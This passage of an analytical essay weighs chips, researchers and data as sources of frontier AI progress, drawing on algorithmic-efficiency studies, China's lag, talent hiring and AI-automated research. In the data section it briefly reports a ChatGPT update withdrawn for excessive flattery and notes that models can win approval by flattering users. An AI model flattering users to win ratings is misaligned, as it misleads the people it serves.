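Mertens and colleagues treat shared progress as a fixed multiplier, equivalent to 7.5 times the compute for small and large models alike. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the largest gains instead differ with model size. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

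They first took a small modern network and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates from other work for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

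Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between network size and the amount of training text multiplies this by another 3.7, and it also matters more at large scale. With the smaller improvements included, the combined reduction in compute is about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better rule, the two changes whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

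The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. But a modest error in the trend would not overturn the main finding. When they varied the difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

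A project with few chips has therefore gained much less from the past decade of published methods than a project with many. For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods have improved only about twentyfold, less than hardware improved over ten years. This supports the hardware-only claim, because a government that buys chips also gets more out of published methods. It also means that part of what looks like shared progress in the previous study is the effect of larger training runs.

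Finding the methods took much less compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. The transformer experiments used 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. About a quarter of the methods needed almost no operations because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some of these still needed many chips for a short test.

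Barnett then asked how many of the 36 could have been developed under a cap on compute. About half could have been if each research team had been limited to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A cap of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that rival states probably already have enough chips to sustain the current pace of invention.

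That conclusion goes too far for the frontier. The count covers only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and most later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale. This matters because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the most valuable methods can look modest in small experiments, and a team that can run only small ones may discard them. Barnett's sample also leaves out whatever the leading companies keep secret. In addition, the compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than chips have become cheaper. If that continues, developing a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and the equivalent of a thousand H100s. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would have used them more sparingly, so more than half of the methods might still have been developed under the caps.

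The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and it cost almost nothing to invent by today's standards. A small team can find such a method, but getting its full value takes a lot of hardware. Google published the transformer, so it no longer explains differences between serious projects. If Google had kept it secret, a rival with equal chips but only LSTMs would have needed about 350 times the compute to keep up in 2023.

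### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

If inventing ideas takes few resources, copying them may take even fewer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a developer can keep up with frontier developers on a tenth of their compute. Many Chinese companies are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

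A company with less compute than its rivals could invent better methods, copy theirs, or train on the output of their models. But it only catches up if it gains more than they do. For example, a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

Poorer companies probably have no advantage in inventing better methods. A shortage of compute may push them to take risks on methods that save it, but richer companies can run far more experiments. Some of the best methods also bring their largest gains in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

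Copying methods is easier. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, some with much less training compute. But the richer companies can copy too, especially from open-weight models. A company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep making progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they probably can't learn everything they need by copying.

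The third route, usually called distillation, is the most promising. A company collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. On a single test, distillation can save an enormous amount of compute, but the amount varies suspiciously from one test to another. Epoch AI guesses that across broader sets of tests, distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold. A much smaller model cannot learn everything the larger one can do, and distilled models sometimes do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. The leading companies can also keep their best models to themselves, which would cut off the supply of answers to train on.

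Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. The argument is sensible, but much of it rests on informed guesses, and it only addresses a tenfold gap. If distillation can make up for a several-fold gap, a company with a third as much compute as the leading companies might keep up comfortably, and its progress would then depend heavily on its staff and methods.

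### How far behind Chinese models are

China is the best test of these guesses, because American export controls have kept its developers short of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones on Epoch AI's index by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. It used nine tests, two of them private, in five fields, and chose them before seeing the results. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind.

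The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on CAISI's private software engineering test it scored 44% against 78%. A lag of several months is therefore consistent with the small percentage gaps that newspapers report, since a 3% gap can mean very little difference or a lag of most of a year, depending on how close the scores are to the test's maximum. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%.

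The case that China had caught up with the US was strongest in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the best American models in a comparison of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the race had been reset. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), so Moonshot did not rely on clever methods alone.

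Within a week, government testers in Britain and the United States had found that Kimi K3 was much less skilled at hacking than the leading American models. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for those models. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so on about 20.

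Later measurements also show a lag. The best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The lag in general capability is probably shorter. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, now mostly Chinese, have trailed by about four months on average since January 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

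A lag of about seven months is roughly what we would expect from China's shortage of chips. If compute and efficiency together advance the frontier ten- to thirtyfold a year, seven months of progress is equivalent to about four to seven times the compute. The United States has received chips with about seven times the computing capacity of China's. This match gives some support to the claim that only hardware matters, but it is partly luck. National totals include chips used to serve customers rather than to train models, and they miss chips that Chinese companies can rent or smuggle.

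The lag could also come from copying. A developer with as many chips as the leader would still be several months behind if it waited to see what worked, because it would then have to work out the method and train a model. In late 2025, the ten best models on the scale that Ho and colleagues built all came from companies with plenty of chips, yet they were spread over about four months' worth of progress.

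## Researchers and engineers

Chips cannot explain why some companies are ahead of others that also have plenty of them, so the next possible explanation is the people who use the chips. Premise 1 is that few people matter and that a big budget cannot produce more of them. A project might be ahead because it employs more researchers than its rivals, because its best researchers are better, or because its staff know things that nobody has written down. A rich government could hire thousands of competent engineers fairly quickly. It would find it harder to attract the best people in the field, and it can get unwritten know-how only from people who already have it.

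### Do more researchers help?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that in science and engineering "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". The world had vastly more scientists after 1970 than before, but he thought the years from 1970 to 2010 brought no more relative change than those from 1930 to 1970. He admitted that he was judging nearly every field from a great distance.

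Yudkowsky's main example was a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the effort. The crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people cannot copy a skill or a train of thought into one another's heads and can only communicate by talking. The example is weaker than it looks because most of the crowd were too unskilled to add anything, as Yudkowsky noted, and because Kasparov had been reading their discussions during the game, as Yudkowsky later learned.

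He also wondered why a ten-person start-up often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. He suggested that an organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes", and that everyone else senses those positions are taken, though he did not find this explanation especially plausible.

Yudkowsky himself listed Hallquist's explanation, that problems keep getting harder, as the most charitable reading of this evidence. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb have since measured this effect for computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they calculated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

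A simple formula shows why such figures do not settle the argument. Suppose a technology improves each year at the rate

g = c × L^λ / A^β

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level the technology has reached and c is a constant. The number λ measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and if λ = 0.3 they make only 23% more. The number β measures how quickly problems get harder. A constant pace with 18 times the researchers fits λ = 1 and a high β, and it fits λ = 0.3 equally well if β is three-tenths as large.

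In the formula, steady growth in the number of researchers leads to a steady rate of progress without any coordination. When progress runs ahead of hiring, problems get harder faster than the staff grows, so progress slows. When progress falls behind hiring, it speeds up. The formula therefore doesn't need the coincidence that Yudkowsky thought the charitable reading required, in which uncoordinated scientific fields happen to hire at exactly the rate that offsets the growing difficulty.

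If a government doubles a project's staff, the effect over a single year depends on λ and hardly at all on β. The long history of science isn't enough to isolate λ, so Yudkowsky's evidence is compatible with either large or small gains from hiring.

### What researchers wanted in 2022

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what holds them back, mainly in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The team gathered addresses for about 27,000 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences and about 3,900 who worked on AI in industry. Fewer than 2% of them responded, giving 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

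When respondents considered their most significant project of the previous five years, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. This mostly confirms the undisputed point that skill is necessary.

The question about extra funding is more useful because it shows how respondents would spend additional money. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they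 had too little compute.

Gelles and colleagues also asked what had driven progress in AI as a whole, and what would drive it next. The table gives the share of respondents who strongly agreed with each answer.

| | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
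| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |

The respondents who ranked talent first for their own projects ranked having more researchers last for the coming decade. These answers are consistent if respondents thought skill mattered more than headcount, roughly as Yudkowsky did. Their expectation that compute would matter less now looks wrong, given how much of the progress since then has come with larger training runs.

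Heavy users of compute were an important exception in the survey. The more compute respondents already used, the more concerned they were about access to it, and CSET adds that heavy users more often made compute their top budget priority. Self-selection may explain part of this, because people who like large experiments go into fields that need them. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute constrains work on large general-purpose models, but say that this affects a small minority of AI researchers. Researchers on a government project to build the most capable AI would belong to that minority.

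Most respondents worked far from the frontier. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities, and many worked on computer vision or robotics. The highest-usage group that Gelles and colleagues charted had used more than 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on their largest project. A cluster of 100,000 chips completes 50,000 GPU-hours in half an hour. People working at the smaller scale may well find a good colleague more valuable than extra machine time, but that is weak evidence about a project where a single training run costs half a billion dollars.

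Newer surveys do cover frontier staff, but they are small and mostly about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people for an OpenAI report. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. People who would make that trade must think some colleagues are replaceable. But the trade was hypothetical, and the question compared colleagues with agents, not with chips for experiments.

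Such surveys may also be unreliable in general. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer similar questions inaccurately.

### Know-how that companies hide

The leading companies' behaviour is better evidence that a few people's knowledge matters. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, and it was well above the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and would not publish the details. Todd agrees in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that help from AI was probably too small to explain the jump. Anthropic probably used more training compute too, so outsiders cannot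 tell how much the research added.

Later that year Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, then removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If rivals lacked only chips, Anthropic would have little such information to protect. Companies tend to keep more secret than they need to, and some of the hidden material concerned compute. Still, Anthropic evidently believes that a competitor could go faster just by knowing what Anthropic's staff know.

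Researchers and engineers take such knowledge with them when they leave. Anthropic was founded in 2021 by a group who had left OpenAI, several of whom had worked on GPT-3. They did not have to rediscover how to train a large language model, and within a few years Anthropic was competing with OpenAI. They also raised billions of dollars for compute, so the example shows the combined effect of know-how and chips.

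### Meta tries to buy talent

Meta already had the chips when it went looking for better researchers, so its case comes close to testing how much researchers matter apart from hardware. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2025 that the company would end the year with more than 1.3 million graphics chips. In April it released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. Meta then paid $14.3 billion in June for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI laboratory.

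Meta also offered individual researchers some of the largest pay packages in the history of science. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years.

This pay seems more reasonable when compared with the cost of hardware. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $250 million buys about 8,000 chips, or 0.6% of the number Zuckerberg had mentioned. A researcher who makes the whole stock 0.6% more productive is worth as much as those extra chips. At a project with 13,000 chips, the same researcher would have to deliver a 64% improvement to justify the same pay. A given percentage improvement is worth more to a project with more chips, so the projects with the most chips have the strongest reason to outbid everyone else for people.

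In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the new team, so the hiring was not simply about increasing headcount. Wang told staff that a smaller group would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Money did not keep everyone at Meta. At least two recruits went back to OpenAI within about a month, and Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research laboratory, left to start a company.

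By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta's chips, money and famous recruits had not put it in front after a year and a half. This gives premise 1 some support, but not much. Nobody knows how far behind Meta would have been without the new staff, and they joined an organisation that others had built. Meta also could not hire whole teams, so it may have hired excellent researchers without getting all the know-how that made them productive elsewhere.

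### DeepSeek grows its own

DeepSeek was in the opposite position, with a good team and too few chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company had no mysterious geniuses. He said its staff were mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students near the end of their degrees, and people a few years out of university.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had some experience at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China.

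These researchers found substantial savings with DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, which combined two main ideas. The network has many specialised parts but uses only a few for each piece of text, and it stores information about earlier text in a compressed form. DeepSeek reported that the model cost 42.5% less to train than the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter model and used 93% less working memory. Liang said the compressed memory began with one young researcher's personal interest, and that the company then formed a team that spent months making it work.

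DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5.6 million to rent. That widely repeated figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and failed attempts.

In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that China could mass-produce people with doctorates but not real scientists, because scientific skill passed down through "rare lineages of implicit experts" in countries with long scientific traditions. DeepSeek is a fairly good counterexample. Its staff learned a great deal from published American work but did not need to have worked alongside the people who did it. A country with strong universities can apparently train its own frontier researchers, though not within the year or so that a swap test allows.

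DeepSeek's experience supports the hardware-only claim in another respect. Liang said that the company's problem had never been money but the American ban on advanced chips. His hedge fund had bought about 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the ban, so DeepSeek had much more compute than a university but much less than Meta. DeepSeek and Meta each looked for the resource they lacked, as one would expect if researchers and compute are complements. A government should therefore work out which of the two it lacks before deciding what to buy.

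### Can a state recruit them?

Most governments would be short of researchers. Ordinary federal salaries in the United States were capped at $195,200 in 2025, and Deitke's reported package was worth about 320 times that per year. The Tech Force, a recruitment scheme the US government announced in December 2025, sought about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. That is enough to attract capable engineers who want to serve, but far too little to compete for the people Meta was recruiting.

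Some people do accept the lower pay. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute tests other organizations' models, which takes fewer staff than building one. The US Army worked around its pay scale in June 2025 by making four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer, part-time officers in its reserve. Part-time advice is a poor substitute for a research team, however.

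Immigration rules matter as much as pay. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, found that of the researchers at American institutions who wrote leading AI papers in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Security clearances normally require citizenship, so a secret American project would exclude many of the best researchers already in the country. In 2022, one respondent to CSET's survey complained that foreign students did amazing doctoral work and then struggled to stay. In September 2025, the government put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, a common route for skilled workers from abroad.

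A state also has to be able to recognise talent. Yudkowsky argued that politicians and funding agencies are bad at telling the real experts from the rest, so they cannot simply offer each expert a million dollars to move. The researchers whom Gelles and colleagues surveyed for CSET seem to have had similar doubts. They considered talent their scarcest resource, but when asked what a government could usefully provide, 325 chose grants, 268 chose compute and only 148 chose technical staff.

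A government can avoid many of these problems by paying a company to do the work with the company's own staff and salaries. The government then gets the researchers who already work there, but hiring more is as hard as it was for Meta.

### Compute that does the research

Premise 1 may matter less as AI systems take over research work, because chips can then supply some of the labour. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour in its research organisation. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's account of OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026).

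The median researcher's use of agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Over 250 working days, the later figure comes to $600,000 a year, about the cost of another well-paid engineer. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

Many of those workdays achieve little. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing better ones. The success rate also varies greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training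 runs but failed at 75% of those involving complex code for running models.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February and 26% six months later. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and Claude itself produces some of the ratings, which is an obvious weakness.

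A 26% share of the work would not speed up research much on its own. If Claude did that share instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

METR estimated a higher actual speed-up, with Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Both figures could be right, since Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, and test scores need not rise in proportion to research labour.

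According to Lorica, however, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. METR saw no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

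### Who decides what to try

Agents seem weakest at judging which research is worth doing, the ability that would make a few people hard to replace. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and people still set the priorities. OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about the agents' judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

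One test of judgment suggests the gap is narrowing. Anthropic had Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice matched up to the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Much of everyday research consists of such decisions, but choosing the next step in a session a capable person has already set up is easier than deciding which project deserves months of work.

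If AI agents improve at carrying out research sooner than at choosing it, large staffs will lose value before the best researchers do. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people still control the direction. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In that scenario, a government would gain little from being able to hire thousands of engineers, and it would have as much difficulty as before recruiting the few people who choose the direction.

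More of the remaining advantage would come from hardware. OpenAI expects compute may become a more important limit on research as other bottlenecks ease, and agents and experiments compete for the same chips. But using chips to automate research also requires a good model. A government that started with chips alone would have to rent a model from a leading company, legally compel a company to hand one over, or use the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. That lag could matter, because the share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in only six months.

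## Data

A government that downloads an open-weight model gets much of what the model learned from its training data without having the data. To train a better model, it needs data of its own. Premise 2 is that this is no obstacle, because data is either public or replaceable with compute.

How true this is depends on the kind of data, since some kinds are far easier to get than others.

| Kind of data | What it adds to a model | Could a small project get it? |
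|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Command of language and general knowledge | Yes, almost free |
| Licensed or bought works | Well-edited writing and specialist knowledge | Single copies are cheap, large archives are not |
| Records of a company's own users | Examples of what people ask for and which answers they accept | Only once it has many users |
| Expert-written tasks and practice environments | Skill at professional work and long tasks | Some, but the leading companies can buy far more |
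| Records only a state holds | Detailed knowledge of particular fields, such as health | Only with the government's permission |

A practice environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or a software project, where an AI agent attempts tasks and a program scores the results.

### Text that is free because nobody pays the writers

Developers pay little for web text beyond the cost of collecting it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word.

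For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, even at this price. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Kandpal and Raffel also found that the text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers they compared, and more than all of it for three. Good writing costs far more than they assumed. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

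The estimate is a poor guide to what a project would pay, because nobody would commission trillions of words that already exist. But it shows how much premise 2 depends on the law. If developers had to pay even a small fraction of these rates, text would become one of their largest expenses, and a small team would have to drop out long before Google did. The team could fall back on text that is out of copyright or has been released for anyone to use. According to Kandpal and Raffel, collections of such text already contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words, though they differ a lot from ordinary web text.

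In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books and its scanning of books it had bought were fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. That sum would pay for three frontier training runs at early-2026 prices, but it was compensation for piracy and is a poor guide to the price of data. Buying half a million printed books at $20 each would have cost $10 million plus the scanning, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

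Large or constantly updated archives cost more. Kandpal and Raffel list licensing deals with publishers such as Wiley and *The Atlantic*, and with the discussion site Reddit, which Google was reported in 2024 to be paying about $60 million a year. These prices favour rich projects, and they may rise because the law is unsettled. Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that courts had not authoritatively resolved how copyright applies to AI training (quoted in the newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, 2026).

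### What developers still pay for

A company with many users can learn from what they do. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, reported in September 2025 that its model for suggesting code handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor retrained the model on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. A newcomer with the same chips but no users could not have run that training.

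But user feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A project also doesn't need many users to reach the frontier. DeepSeek trained R1 before its chatbot became popular.

Developers also pay people to produce data. According to *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, the data company Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI $870 million. Surge's workers earned around $30 an hour, and much of their work was comparing chatbot answers. The article calls the workers' preferences a crude signal, since a model can win approval by flattering users. Developers have therefore turned to specialists who write difficult tasks and the criteria for grading the answers. Weinberg and Hornstein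 report on Mercor, one of the companies that supply these specialists, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

Practice environments are another growing expense. According to the news-analysis site AllMind AI, Anthropic was considering in 2025 whether to spend over $1 billion on them within a year. A small team could not afford that, but it is little compared with what Anthropic spends on chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes plans that would come to $57 billion a year even if spread over a decade, and $1 billion is less than 2% of that. Much of the compute will serve customers, so data's share of research spending is probably higher, perhaps several per cent.

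Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its research budget to get the most progress per dollar, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the company has 1% more of that input. Suppose paid data takes 5% of the budget, and the share stays the same as spending grows. Ten times as much paid data would then raise output by only 12%, because 10^0.05 is about 1.12.

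This is a fairly good argument that buying more data would not transform a leading project, but budget shares cannot measure the value of data that is free, such as web text, or that a company cannot buy, such as a rival's user records. The 5% is also a guess, since Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

Companies behave as if their data gives them an advantage. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, by Buteau, cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop using Scale AI when Meta bought a stake in it, because Scale's other customers feared that Meta would learn their methods. Someone who sees the tasks a laboratory orders can guess what it is trying to teach its models. The developer effects measured by Mertens and colleagues would also partly reflect data quality. If two leading companies exchanged their tasks and environments,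 the one behind might well take the lead within a year, though outsiders cannot check this.

A government might find it easy to produce expert data. At $100 an hour, $1 billion buys ten million hours of expert work, or about 5,000 people working for a year. The US government employs about two million civilians, including doctors, engineers and lawyers, so it could supply that much labour with 0.25% of its staff. It would still need people who know which tasks are worth writing.

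### Chips in place of data

Compute can replace human examples when a program can check the answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, this way on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, without first showing it human-written reasoning. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

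This kind of training uses compute in place of worked solutions, but people still have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. This is much harder for legal advice or a business plan than for arithmetic or code with tests, which is one reason developers pay experts and buy training environments.

Distillation also replaces human examples, and it can be very cheap. In *LLM2LLM* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated extra examples for a smaller model for less than $4 per experiment, far less than people would have charged. But the leading project has no stronger model to learn from.

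A project with plenty of chips may also be able to learn more from the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the compute spent on the first stage of training grows fourfold. They therefore looked for the best way to train when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. They trained networks on only 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount, and measured each network's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

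The standard approach is to build a larger network and have it read the text several times. This soon stops working, because the network memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by strengthening weight decay, a technique that keeps the connections in the network from growing too strong. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then kept falling as the networks grew, according to the formula

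loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Next, Kim and colleagues trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble, and it helps because each network may pick up on different patterns in the same text. The table compares the lowest loss for each method, with the last two rows extrapolated to unlimited compute.

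| Method | Lowest loss | Worth how much text under the standard method? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The best ensemble actually trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, and gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text. Developers who want to use compute efficiently train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so they would use 200 million tokens to train a network of 10 million parameters. The ensemble's five networks were each 140 times that size and were trained on the text at least eight times over, which took more than 5,000 times as much compute. Only a project with far more chips than it needed to train on its text would do this, but the leading projects may be heading towards that position.

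Kim and colleagues also found that a network can learn from its own output. They had a network of 300 million parameters generate text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new network of the same size on the mixture. The new network clearly beat the old one. Earlier studies had found that models can deteriorate when trained on model-written text, but mixing in the real text seems to have prevented this.

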